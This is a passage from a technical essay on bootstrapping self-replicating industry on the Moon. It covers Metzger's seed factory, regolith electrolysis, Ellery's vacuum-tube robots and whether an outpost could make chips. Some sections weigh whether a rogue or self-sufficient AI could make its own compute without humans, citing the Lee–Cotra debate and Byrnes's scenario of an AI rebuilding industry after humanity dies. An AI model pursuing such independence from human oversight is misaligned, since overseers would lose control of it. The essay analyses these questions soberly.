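The targets of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% are inputs to the spreadsheet. The paper gives a mass, a power demand and an output for the excavators, refinery and printers, but none of these for a lithography machine, a crystal grower or a plant that purifies chemicals. It allows only for buildings, with generation 3.0 making 80 tonnes of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories and generation 4.0 setting aside ten tonnes of metal to reinforce them. The spreadsheet therefore calculates how an industry would grow if it could make chips by its fifth generation, but it can't show that this is possible.

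Metzger and colleagues argue that with a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Even if they do, the work involved would be much greater than the comparison suggests, because companies on Earth buy most of the parts of a lithography machine from specialised suppliers. Metzger wrote in 2016 that Isaac Newton could not have built a smartphone even with detailed instructions, because his world lacked the supply chain. He meant this as a reason to build a full supply chain in space, but it also shows that having the knowledge from Earth removes only one of the obstacles. The spreadsheet has no evidence on whether a small chip plant could do without most of that supply chain.

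Earth also provides the operators, who control the lunar robots remotely in the early generations, using a simulation to cope with the delay of about 2.5 seconds. A larger industry needs more operators, so the robots need to become more independent. Metzger and colleagues describe the robots' progress on a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which runs from insect-like machines that follow fixed responses to human-like ones that reason abstractly. Full closure under their plan requires only the mouse-like level, at which robots learn from success and failure. They expected robots to reach that level by 2030.

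This assumption has held up better than any other in the plan. AI models can already reason abstractly, which Moravec expected to come last, but that ability does not give a robot manual skill. An on-site AI could replace the operators on Earth and store the designs locally, but if deliveries stopped before generation 5.0, the industry would still have only a half-finished chip plant and the chips it had in stock.

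Machines also break down, and the spreadsheet accounts for this only indirectly. It retires nearly all the machines after each generation, so in practice old machines could stand in for new ones that failed. In 2016 Metzger called the model simplistic and said it might prove far too simple without people on site to find faults and make repairs. He expected frequent failures and warned that a replacement robot could fail in the same way as the original several times before anyone understood the cause. He therefore assumed that the industry would grow up around a crewed outpost.

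A newer simulation shows how much repairs can matter. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes work by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. Their 1.5-tonne seed keeps its imported processors in one central machine, which builds simple 15-kilogram robots that are up to 95% local by mass. Growth was gradual over 180 simulated days. A shortage of potassium for batteries could stop the seed from making new robots even when it had plenty of metal. In one test, Yordanov and Sotirov switched off the rover that rescues broken robots and made motors fail faster. The central machine built six robots, and none worked in the end. Their inputs are scenario values too, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a real outpost would fail. But it shows that growth can fall to zero for reasons that a balance of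 mass and energy would miss.

The cost estimate also leaves out the chip plant. Metzger applies the International Space Station's cost per ton (about $150 billion for 420 tons) to the 48 to 168 tons that his plan would put into low Earth orbit. This gives $17 billion to $60 billion, or up to $2 billion a year over three decades. He considers this high because factory equipment doesn't have to meet crew safety standards. However, the estimate covers only hardware launched from Earth, so it excludes the work of developing a chip plant that robots could build from lunar materials, which could be one of the most expensive parts of the project.

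### How far the early steps have come

The first generation needs power, metal, oxygen and solar cells, and engineers have made progress on all of them. The machines in the first landing need about 64 kilowatts, including 40 for the printers. *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity* (Dossett, 2026) describes a 20-metre solar array for the lunar south pole, designed to supply more than 10 kilowatts. About six of these arrays would power all the machines.

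The leading method for extracting metal and oxygen is molten regolith electrolysis, which melts the soil and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode, and metals and silicon collect at the other. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Kennedy Space Center in late 2024, in which a reactor from the Houston company Lunar Resources processed 25 kilograms of simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber. The reactor produced 575 grams of oxygen after two days of heating and nine hours of electrolysis, according to *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026). Lunar soil is about 40% oxygen by mass, so the reactor extracted only about 6% of the available oxygen.

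The test allows a rough check on the refinery in the Metzger plan, which has to produce 3.15 kilograms of metal an hour from 10 kilowatts of electricity. The test reactor drew about 9 kilowatts. Removing 575 grams of oxygen leaves at most two kilograms of metal, even if all the oxygen came from iron oxide, so the reactor made no more than about 0.2 kilograms an hour. The refinery would have to make about 14 times as much metal from nearly the same power.

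It may be possible to close this gap. Toro Medina and colleagues explain that the current limits how much oxygen a reactor can release. At 210 amps the limit is about 63 grams an hour, which the reactor roughly reached. Producing 3.15 kilograms of iron an hour would take about 3,000 amps, or some 136 kilowatts at the test's 45 volts. To stay within 10 kilowatts, the refinery would have to run at about 3 volts and get most of its heat elsewhere. Metzger and colleagues intend to supply some of that heat with concentrated sunlight. NASA's Carbothermal Reduction Demonstration, described in *Prototype Demonstration of an Integrated Solar Concentrator System and Carbothermal Reactor*, has already paired a sun-tracking concentrator with a reactor that extracts oxygen from simulated soil.

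Running continuously is probably the bigger problem. The planned refinery would take in 20 kilograms of soil an hour for two years, about 245 tonnes, whereas the test handled a single batch. Toro Medina and colleagues list a reusable reactor and equipment for feeding in soil and removing the products as future work. Until those exist, the metal stays in a solid lump at the bottom of the reactor.

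Blue Origin has gone furthest towards electronics. Its Blue Alchemist project uses the same kind of electrolysis to make solar cells, wire, metals and oxygen, and refines the silicon to the purity that solar cells need, according to the company's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*. Moon Monday's *Blue origin to hunt for a lunar oasis* reports that the project passed its critical design review in 2025 and has a $34.7 million award from NASA. The company aimed to show the system working by itself in a simulated lunar environment by 2026, and *From moon dust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026) described the company as preparing for a demonstration that year.

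Solar cells are the right product for this stage, but they need no fine patterning and tolerate flaws that would ruin a processor. Success with Blue Alchemist would therefore support generations 1.0 and 2.0 of the plan but would be weak evidence for generation 5.0.

No one is carrying out the plan as a whole. A larger study that Metzger hoped for had not been funded by 2016, and *Lunar Innovation Park*, a 2026 paper that cites the plan, concludes that a clear and practical path to a lunar economy has yet to emerge. Metzger argued in 2016 that governments would have to lead because the industry might take decades to pay back more than it costs, which is too long for most investors. Space Settlement Progress' *Rapid bootstrapping for faster ignition of off-Earth industry development* reports that he has since argued for "pre-economic bootstrapping", in which governments, wealthy individuals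 and citizens' movements pay for the early stages.

Companies have the least reason to go along with him on the chip plant. Oxygen, metal and solar cells can earn money or save freight from the first year, but a chip plant would take far longer to pay for itself.

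## The case for replacing chips with vacuum tubes

Metzger and colleagues plan for an eventual lunar chip plant but never describe it in detail. Ellery would leave out the plant and build his robots with vacuum tubes instead of chips. These glass-bulb devices amplified and switched signals in radios and early computers until transistors replaced them.

Ellery argues that drills, pumps, lathes, rovers and 3D printers are all arrangements of electric motors and control circuits, and that a control circuit needs a component that can amplify or switch a current. He therefore names the electric motor and the vacuum tube as two key components of a self-copying factory. A printer that could make both could make any robot, including more printers. In *The Machine to End All Machines* (2018), he envisages the whole factory as a roving machine of around ten tonnes, a tenth of the mass of the NASA seed.

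The case for vacuum tubes depends on ruling out transistors. Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022) argues that an outpost could not make them because the Moon lacks the usual chemicals, the process needs tightly controlled conditions and extreme temperatures, solid-state devices cope badly with lunar heat, cold and radiation, and chip plants cost too much. His *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* puts that cost at around 10 billion and counts about 30 physical and chemical processes in chipmaking.

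Those two figures describe a modern chip plant, which a motor controller doesn't need. Ellery's case against transistors is much weaker if a far cruder plant would be enough, and he doesn't estimate what one would cost. The point about heat and radiation is weak too. He notes that the Apollo Guidance Computer used magnetic memory, but its logic ran on silicon integrated circuits, which worked on the Moon.

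His estimate of the savings is also generous. He assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, a hundred times his figure for low Earth orbit, so a one-tonne seed would cost $2 billion to deliver. Metzger and colleagues use a multiplier of four, which at today's price for a full Falcon 9 load brings the cost to about $13 million. That removes most of the financial reason to avoid imports, though it would not help an outpost cut off from Earth.

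### How a tube amplifies and switches

The basic amplifying tube, the triode, has three electrodes in a vacuum. A current heats the cathode until electrons escape from its surface. A positive voltage on the anode, a few millimetres away, pulls them across the gap. The grid, a mesh or spiral of thin wire, sits between the cathode and the anode. A small negative voltage on the grid repels the electrons, so fewer get through, and a small change in that voltage makes a large change in the current reaching the anode.

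To turn this into amplification, an engineer puts a resistor *R* in the anode's supply line, so that a change in current becomes a change in voltage. The gain is

gain = μ*R* / (*R* + *r*)

where μ measures how much more strongly the grid controls the current than the anode does, and *r* is the tube's internal resistance. A common small triode has a μ of 20 and an *r* of 10,000 ohms. With a 20,000-ohm resistor the gain is about 13, so a one-volt change at the grid moves the output by 13 volts.

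The same tube works as a switch. A sufficiently negative grid voltage stops the current, and the output rises to the full supply voltage. When the grid voltage rises again, the output falls. In 1930 the physicist Bruno Rossi connected several tubes so that they gave a signal only when pulses from all his particle detectors arrived together. *The Birth of Electronics* describes this as apparently the first logic gate made from tubes, and points out that an inverting version would be enough to build any logic circuit and any memory cell.

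Gas ruins a vacuum tube because electrons collide with it, the resulting ions bombard the cathode, and oxygen poisons the cathode's hot surface. Tube makers on Earth pump the air out, bake the parts, seal the glass and leave a reactive metal inside to absorb any remaining gas. The vacuum on the Moon is better than in most of those tubes. Ellery thinks a lunar tube might need no envelope, although he would keep one to protect against dust. An envelope would also help near a factory that extracts oxygen from molten soil, because the escaping oxygen would spoil the vacuum around it.

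### What each part needs

| Part | Material | Where Ellery would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathode | Tungsten, coated with calcium oxide and alumina | Metal from meteorites; coating from anorthite, a common lunar mineral |
| Anode and grid | Nickel | Metal from meteorites |
| Connecting wires | Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt | Metal from meteorites |
| Envelope | Fused silica glass or ceramic | Anorthite |

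The list is short, as Ellery says, but most of it depends on finding asteroid metal. In his 2018 paper, he estimates that meteoritic material makes up only 1% of lunar soil on average, and he proposes drilling for buried deposits at impact sites. Nobody has yet found one that an outpost could mine. Tungsten is the scarcest ingredient, and iron meteorites typically contain about one part per million, or a gram per tonne of metal. If a filament takes ten milligrams, a tonne yields enough for about 100 tubes, provided the refinery can recover a trace that small. That quantity is tolerable, but extracting it takes the kind of chemistry that the NASA team avoided by designing its factory to work without copper.

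The coating matters more than Ellery first allowed. In 2016 he considered it inessential and left it out to avoid extracting calcium. Richardson's law gives the current a hot surface emits per square centimetre:

*J* = *A* *T*² e^(−*W*/*kT*)

*T* is the absolute temperature, *W* the energy an electron needs to escape, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *A* a constant of the material, about 60 for tungsten. For bare tungsten, *W* is 4.5 electronvolts. At 1,200°C, the top of the range Ellery gives for a cathode, bare tungsten emits around 50 billionths of an amp per square centimetre, too little to be useful. It needs about 2,200°C to reach a quarter of an amp per square centimetre. By 2022 Ellery had put the calcium oxide coating back in his design, though calcium oxide is a poorer emitter than the barium and strontium oxides that commercial makers used.

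Sealing the tube is also difficult. Manufacturers chose Kovar because it expands with heat at nearly the same rate as certain glasses that contain boron. Fused silica hardly expands at all, so a Kovar wire sealed straight into it would probably crack the joint. A ceramic envelope would avoid the problem.

Ellery's factory would also import salt, because it needs chlorine to make silicone insulation and sodium to grow quartz crystals for sensors, and both are scarce on the Moon. He deliberately leaves the design short of full closure and sees this as an advantage, because whoever controls the salt can stop the machines from copying themselves without limit. But an outpost with a large store of salt would escape that control for a long time, since the factory recycles the chlorine and salt doesn't wear out.

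### Circuits in place of a processor

A conventional computer made of tubes would be enormous, as Ellery accepts. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, used almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts, or about 8.6 watts per tube. Ellery counts 2,200 logic gates even in the 8051, a microcontroller design from 1980. At two tubes per gate and ENIAC's power per tube, a tube version of the 8051 would draw about 38 kilowatts, more than half the power that all the machines in Metzger's first landing need.

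His substitute is an analogue neural network. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a function that flattens extreme values. In a circuit, the inputs can be voltages and the weights can be resistors. The current through each resistor depends on both, and the currents add where they meet at a junction. A few resistors and one amplifier therefore do a calculation for which a processor would have to fetch numbers from memory and write the result back.

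Ellery favours recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs and so can store information about earlier inputs. Mathematicians have proved that such networks can perform any computation a computer can, and he cites a version with just nine neurons. But such proofs assume that a neuron can hold a number with unlimited digits. A physical neuron accurate to 1% can hold only about 100 distinct levels, so nine of them would store about 60 bits in total.

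He also argues that neural networks grow far more slowly than processors as tasks become harder, but the theorem he cites doesn't show this. It converts a circuit of *z* logic gates into a network with fewer layers, which is faster but may need about *z*^(1+*e*) neurons, where a larger *e* saves more layers. For the 8051 and an *e* of 0.5, that allows around 100,000 neurons. His own circuits are small because their tasks are simple.

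Programs would be stored in magnetic core memory, which needs mostly the same materials as a motor. A small ring of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, holds each bit, and the rings are threaded on a grid of wires. Two wires cross at each ring. To flip a ring's magnetism, each of its two wires carries half the current needed, so only the ring where they cross changes. The rings keep their state without power.

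The 3D printer would read a design from core memory and print the neural circuit for the job, where an ordinary factory would load new software. Ellery (2022), in *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?*, compares this to Turing's original model of a computer, with the printer as the part that writes. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, proposes copying the design to the next factory's core memory by magnetic induction.

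The size of the design is a serious obstacle to using core memory, which needs one ring per bit. Freitas and Zachary estimate 272 billion bits for the NASA seed. At a milligram each, the rings would have a mass of 272 tonnes, nearly three times that of the seed itself. A machine that made and threaded one ring a second would need over 8,000 years. Ellery's factory is smaller and has fewer kinds of parts, but core memory would be practical only if the factory needed thousands of times less information. A few imported memory chips would solve the problem for as long as they lasted.

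### What Ellery's group has built

The group has made parts of motors. The first printed motor had friction problems because the printer laid down its plastic in coarse layers. A metal version turned only about once a second because it ran on alloy wires that had to heat and cool on every cycle. By 2018 the group had printed a rotor from plastic filled with iron powder and shown that flat coils, patterned with light, could replace windings in a test motor. The printed stator, the part that stays still, failed because its field of three gauss, about six times the Earth's, was too weak to spin the rotor even with 900 turns of wire.

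The group deposited strips of aluminium on silicone, a first step towards printed wiring, and used a two-neuron circuit to steer a desktop rover around obstacles. Later work tested two networks designed to learn. The first existed only in simulation and used two tubes for each adjustable weight. Its sub-circuits worked separately, but the assembled network failed to update its weights in training, and Ellery suspected that the tube-based weights were the cause.

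The second network was built in hardware and guided a small rover past obstacles. It used transistor amplifiers, commercial multiplier chips and an Arduino controller board, and someone turned knobs by hand to set the weights indicated by the training circuit. It is decent evidence that analogue circuits can handle simple steering, but it provides no evidence about vacuum tubes.

In 2018 Ellery wrote that his group had yet to print a vacuum tube. The closest it has come since is a magnetron, the tube that generates microwaves in a kitchen oven. In *Multi-Material 3D Printing of a Magnetron*, Valsalan, Walls Perez and Ellery (2024) took apart a commercial magnetron, redesigned it with eight internal vanes instead of ten, and simulated the new design in copper and in aluminium. The two versions performed almost identically, but both resonated at about 5.0 gigahertz, 13% below the 5.8 gigahertz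 target. The team then printed the copper parts in 25 hours.

The researchers who printed parts of a magnetron had not yet joined them, pumped out the air or switched the tube on. They did not print the cathode, the steel cap or the ceramic seals. The metal was a commercial copper-tellurium alloy, and copper is scarce in lunar soil. The printer fused metal powder with a laser, a method that Ellery's 2018 paper rules out for the Moon because powder is hard to control there and lasers waste power. A magnetron also has no grid, the finest part of a triode, so even a working one would not show whether a printer can make a grid.

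Nobody appears to have printed a vacuum tube from simulated lunar soil. The magnetron is the only printed tube on Carleton University's list of the group's papers as of July 2026. The list also includes work on extracting aluminium, the metal the group wants for its second magnetron, from simulated soil. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (Ellery, 2024) sets out a design for the complete factory and judges it by its physical output relative to its inputs. Nobody can judge the tubes that way without knowing how much energy a printed one requires and how long it works.

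Other engineers have made progress with wiring. A project described in ESA (2026) is turning the metallic residue left after oxygen extraction into conductive inks and powders. The project uses simulated soil, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *Researchers turn lunar soil into moon-made electronics*. Such inks could form circuit tracks, but switching would still require a tube or transistor.

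### What tubes can control

In 1952 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that cut metal according to instructions on punched tape. Its controls contained a few hundred vacuum tubes and some relays, but no transistors. The tape gave the distance to move along each of three axes. The tubes converted these distances into streams of pulses, each of which signalled a movement of half a thousandth of an inch, about 13 micrometres, along one axis. A feedback circuit compared the commanded position with the measured one and drove the motor until they matched.

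A workshop could make precise parts with tube-controlled machines. The control cabinets for one such mill took up about as much room as the mill itself, which is acceptable for a machine bolted to the floor. But people had to work out the cutter's path beforehand and punch it into tape, and for complicated shapes this took far longer than the cutting.

On a lunar site, a few imported computers could do that planning while locally made tubes ran the motors. This is a more modest role than Ellery intends for his idea, but it is the most useful one in a cut-off outpost. An outpost that would otherwise run out of motor controllers first could save its chips for work that tubes can't do.

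### What they cannot compute

A rogue AI would need vacuum tubes to run a large AI model, and they can't. ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions a second on 150 kilowatts, or 30 joules per addition. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. That is about 200 billion times as many operations a second and 40 trillion times as many per joule.

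ENIAC added ten-digit decimal numbers, while the H100's figure counts additions and multiplications of 16-bit numbers with three or four significant digits. Even if one ENIAC addition were worth 100 of the H100's operations, ENIAC would still use about 400 billion times as much energy for the same work. Without that allowance, matching one H100 would take 200 billion ENIACs and 3 × 10^16 watts, more than twice the sunlight that falls on the whole Moon.

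Later tube computers were hardly more efficient than ENIAC. The SAGE air-defence computers of the late 1950s drew up to three megawatts to execute about 75,000 instructions a second, or up to about 40 joules per instruction.

Ellery's analogue networks would do better than that because every weight is in use all the time, but they still need hardware for each weight. A model with 100 billion weights, built like his simulated network with two tubes per weight, would need 200 billion tubes, which would draw 200 gigawatts at one watt each. Using fixed resistors for the weights would eliminate most of the tubes, but the model could then no longer learn, and someone would have to print 100 billion accurate resistors.

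This conflicts with his more recent work, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, which argues that a self-copying probe needs a sufficiently capable AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning and is constrained so that it can't do harm. The rover's network had only two neurons in its hidden layer. Any AI capable of managing a mine would need imported chips.

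### Wear, power and labour

Vacuum tubes can last for decades, although ordinary radio tubes often lasted only a few thousand hours. They fail as the cathode slowly loses its coating or evaporates and emits fewer electrons. Ellery cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years, between 1935 and 1961. The first transatlantic telephone cable is better evidence than one exceptional tube, since it relied on some 300 tubes on the sea floor from 1956 until 1978. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, recalled that the machine lost about one tube every two days, or about 1% of its tubes a year.

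Those engineers ran their tubes gently, and the cable's makers used very pure materials and tested each tube at length. A tube printed from meteorite nickel might fail much sooner. Heating and cooling also break tubes, so Ellery recommends burying them in regolith and never switching them off. Away from the Moon's poles, they would need power through a two-week night. At ENIAC's 8.6 watts per tube, 10,000 tubes would need about 30 megawatt-hours of storage.

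Making replacement tubes would take only a small share of an outpost's labour. Suppose the outpost has 1,000 robots with 20 motors each and eight tubes per motor, or 160,000 tubes in all. If the tubes run constantly and last 10,000 hours, about 380 must be replaced each day. At one robot-hour per tube, that would occupy 23 robots working 70% of the time, just over 2% of the fleet. This assumes that robots can mount a filament and a grid as well as skilled factory workers did. Printing might help. According to Mobility Engineering's *Startup Develops Manufacturing Breakthrough for Traveling-Wave Tubes*, the American company Elve has cut the production time of a specialised microwave tube from over a year to weeks by printing it in layers.

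Power use is harder to reduce. A small tube amplifier of the 1950s used two tubes and about six watts. With four amplifiers per motor, a 20-motor robot would use nearly 500 watts for control circuits alone, which would quickly drain a mobile robot's batteries. Tubes also pass small currents at high voltage, while most motors need large currents at low voltage, so the outpost would need relays or extra generators between the tubes and the motors.

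Precision is also difficult. An analogue circuit that drifts by 1% misplaces a tool by up to a centimetre on a one-metre axis. The MIT mill avoided this by counting pulses, but needed around a hundred tubes per axis. Printing adds further errors. Ellery's 2018 paper reports an accuracy of about 50 micrometres for laser-printed metal and a poorer finish for electron beams. The gap between grid and cathode in a small triode is often only a few times 50 micrometres, so tubes from one batch would amplify by different amounts. Ellery expects learning circuits to compensate for poor components, but learning was the function that failed in his simulation.

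Sensing would also be worse. Ellery proposes detecting light with selenium, the material of early photocells, and position with variable resistors or simple optical encoders. Television cameras used tubes for decades, so an outpost could probably make some kind of camera, but recognising a cracked part in the picture would again take a computer.

### Other simple devices

A relay is an electromagnet that closes a switch. It uses the same materials as a motor, has no heater, and carries large currents with almost no loss, so it suits the jobs tubes do worst. Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues proposed relay circuits for simple lunar robots in 2002. But relays take milliseconds to act, and bare metal contacts tend to weld together in a vacuum, so relays would need sealed cases or contacts with special surfaces.

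*3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* (Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues, 2025) reports a desktop printer that makes its own motors, solenoids, magnetic memory and control elements. This is close to what Ellery wants from a printer, and it needs no tubes. But printers of this type build with plastic, which he would ration on the Moon because carbon is scarce there.

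Nanoscale vacuum-channel transistors move electrons across a tiny empty gap on a chip, and their attraction is speed. Halfacree, in *Researchers Solve a Roadblock in an Unusual Approach to Chip-Making*, reports that a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shaoxing University has overcome one obstacle to shrinking tubes to that scale. These transistors offer little to an outpost, because making them requires much of the equipment used for ordinary chips, which Ellery chose tubes to avoid.

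Thin-film transistors are a stronger rival to vacuum tubes. Ellery rejects the plastic kind because they are unstable, perform modestly, and need carbon compounds that would be hard to make on the Moon. His objection does not cover the amorphous silicon transistors in ordinary flat screens, which are a few micrometres across, run cool and need no purified crystal. Factories deposit them on glass from silicon-bearing gas, then pattern and etch each layer. These steps are coarser than those in a modern chip plant but of the same kind.

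## Whether chips can be made without a whole economy behind them

An outpost that could make even crude transistors would have little need for vacuum tubes. Sceptics doubt that an outpost could make them, because chip-making depends on materials, machines and skills that thousands of other companies supply.

### Suppliers, purity and unwritten knowledge

In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would need people to make its chips for at least ten to twenty years. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To make that light, a machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and it has more than 5,000 suppliers. A plant that uses them also needs millions of gallons of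 ultrapure water a day, hundreds of special chemicals and air with less than one dust particle per cubic foot.

The essay adds that suppliers can't simply shrink. A company that makes photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, also sells to car and medical-device makers, and would probably drop the product if it lost those customers. This is a serious worry for an economy in decline on Earth, but it matters less to an outpost, which can run a chemical plant at a loss for as long as it has power and robots. The outpost's problem is instead the mass of the equipment.

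Peter Marinko, a metallurgist in Uppsala, points out in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), published on the website Centauri Dreams, that a furnace needs a lining that survives great heat, and making the lining takes a furnace. He knows of no study that has worked through this loop as a process engineer would, accounting for every flow of material. He counts wire insulation among the vitamin parts, along with chips and bearings. A modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and he writes that fitting such a plant into even a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem".

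The NASA team had partial answers on linings and insulation. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to its report, proposes furnace linings of alumina cement and wires wrapped in thread spun from molten basalt. Marinko thinks mineral insulation is brittle and heavy, and the NASA team offered its scheme only to argue that it was plausible. His point about chips has the same weakness as Ellery's, because the tens of thousands of inputs are what a modern plant uses.

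The argument from know-how is harder to answer. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

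*The Silicon Leash* supplies some evidence for his view. The Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly got more than 80% of its 5-nanometre chips to work, while Samsung stayed below 50% with the same ASML machines. These figures are second-hand, since neither company routinely publishes its yields. The essay makes the same comparison at 3 nanometres, where it is less convincing because Samsung had moved to a new transistor design and TSMC had not. TSMC also brings American engineers for its Arizona plant to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training.

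Unwritten knowledge matters for the most advanced chips but should matter much less for crude ones, mainly because they take fewer steps. An advanced chip goes through about 1,000 steps. If each step went right 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 would work. The American student Sam Zeloof made his first chip at home in 66 steps, according to Hackaday's *More details on that first home made lithographically produced IC* (2018). At the same success rate, about half of his chips would work.

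### Two replies from Cotra and one from Byrnes

Cotra thinks AI may already have the missing knowledge when the people vanish, because companies have a commercial reason to train it on the work that fab technicians do. If not, a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, objected that companies have less reason to automate the many obscure jobs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those. This disagreement is one reason Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years and Lee in about fifty.

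Training on existing fabs would help an AI at an outpost less than an AI on Earth. Companies will train AI on their own plants, and the right settings for an EUV machine are no use in a small plant with home-made tools. A general ability to diagnose faults would carry over better.

Trial and error suits an outpost well if the chips are simple. Zeloof's process took twelve hours, so a plant running it around the clock could make about 700 attempts a year. A company that sends a design to a conventional chip plant waits 12 to 16 weeks for each new version, according to Reyes in *A Cutting-Edge Chip Fab Costs $28 Billion*. That allows three or four attempts a year, although the company can test many variations in each.

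Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that the supply chain has to be so large. He argues that companies have optimised it for cost, and that a chain designed for simplicity would look very different. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a focused beam of electrons. It can draw finer lines than EUV, and the machine is much easier to build. It is so slow, though, that competing with ordinary plants would take millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would build that, but an AI rebuilding industry for itself might.

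Byrnes grants that this would take a long time. In his scenario all humans on Earth have died, and the AI can use the chips in abandoned houses and data centres while it works. A cut-off outpost would have only its stockpile, so it would have much less time. Electron beams also replace only one part of chip-making, and the rest has to get simpler too.

### Making a chip, step by step

Chip-making starts with very pure silicon. To make a transistor work, engineers replace roughly one silicon atom in ten million with boron or phosphorus, so stray atoms of these elements must be much rarer than that. Making the transistors larger barely relaxes this requirement. Making only a few chips helps because they need little silicon. A wafer 100 millimetres across and half a millimetre thick weighs only nine grams, so a small plant could pass the same rod of silicon through a zone refiner repeatedly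 until it was pure enough.

The silicon then has to solidify as a single crystal. In the usual method, a machine dips a seed crystal into molten silicon and slowly pulls it out, and the melt freezes onto the seed in the same orientation. A saw cuts the crystal into wafers, which a polisher makes flat. A smaller crystal needs a smaller furnace, but it has to be nearly as perfect as a big one.

Heating the wafer to around 1,000°C in oxygen or steam grows a layer of glass on it. This glass insulates the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. A pinhole in the glass ruins the transistor, and traces of sodium make its behavior drift, so even a crude plant has to keep this step clean. A thicker layer tolerates more flaws, but the transistor then needs a higher voltage.

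The next step, lithography, benefits most from coarse features. The plant coats the wafer with photoresist, shines a pattern onto it and washes away the exposed parts. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes a $3,000 machine that projects the pattern with a modified video projector and resolves details under two micrometres. Its pattern stays in focus over a depth of about 6.6 micrometres, by the usual rule of wavelength divided by the square of the lens's numerical aperture. The same rule gives 0.12 micrometres for a standard EUV machine, so its wafers must be much flatter.

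Dust also matters less when a chip's lines are wider, because a speck much smaller than a line can't cut it. The formula in the international clean-room standard implies that air holds about 3,400 times fewer particles above 5 micrometres than above 0.1 micrometres.

Etching removes whatever the resist leaves uncovered. Acid is the simplest way to do it, but it etches sideways about as fast as it etches down, so etching through a layer 0.3 micrometres thick widens the gap by about 0.3 micrometres on each side. That is tolerable in a line 10 micrometres wide but would destroy a line 0.1 micrometres wide, so advanced plants use complicated plasma machines instead.

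Commercial plants add boron or phosphorus by shooting the atoms into the wafer with an ion implanter, a particle accelerator that weighs tonnes. A crude plant can instead paint on a liquid containing them and heat the wafer until the atoms soak in. The atoms also spread sideways by up to a micrometre or so, which matters only if the transistors are small.

Finally, the plant evaporates aluminium onto the wafer and etches it into wires. Evaporation requires a good vacuum, which the Moon already has. A simple chip needs one or two layers of wiring, and an advanced one needs more than a dozen. Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it, which is another reason to keep the features large. Zeloof's first chip used four patterns in all.

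Zeloof's *Second IC* lists the chemicals used in a process with 10-micrometre features: water, alcohol, acetone, phosphoric acid, nitric acid, hydrofluoric acid, a developer, a phosphorus source and photoresist. A more standard version would also need silane, a toxic and explosive gas. Photoresist was the only major chemical he found hard to buy, and he did not finish his attempt to make his own. A film one micrometre thick on a 100-millimetre wafer contains about nine milligrams of resist, so a kilogram would coat more than 1,000 wafers even if the coating machine wasted 99% of it. An outpost could import resist instead of making it, but commercial resists usually keep for only about a year.

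Three steps remain hard at any scale: purifying the silicon, growing the crystal and keeping the gate insulation clean. None requires a state-of-the-art plant, but hobbyists and small plants tend to avoid all three by buying good wafers.

### Writing patterns with electrons

An electron-beam writer works much like the picture tube in an old television. A hot or very sharp cathode emits electrons, a high voltage accelerates them, and magnetic coils focus them to a spot a few nanometres wide. Electric or magnetic fields steer the spot across the wafer, and another field turns the beam aside when it should not write. The machine needs no mask, the master copy of the pattern that most optical machines project.

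The writing time depends on how much charge the resist needs:

*t* = *D* × *A* / *I*

*D* is the dose, the charge per unit of area, *A* is the area exposed and *I* is the beam current. With a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes, one square centimetre takes 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. A chip of that area with 30 layers takes 25 hours. This assumes the beam exposes the whole area of every layer. Real patterns cover only part of it, which shortens the exposure, but moving and aligning the wafer adds time.

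For simple chips this is quite workable. If a motor controller occupies ten square millimetres, one machine could write ten controllers in 25 hours, or about 3,500 a year. That could be enough for a modest outpost, but a one-tonne stockpile of one-gram controllers would contain as many as the machine could write in nearly 300 years.

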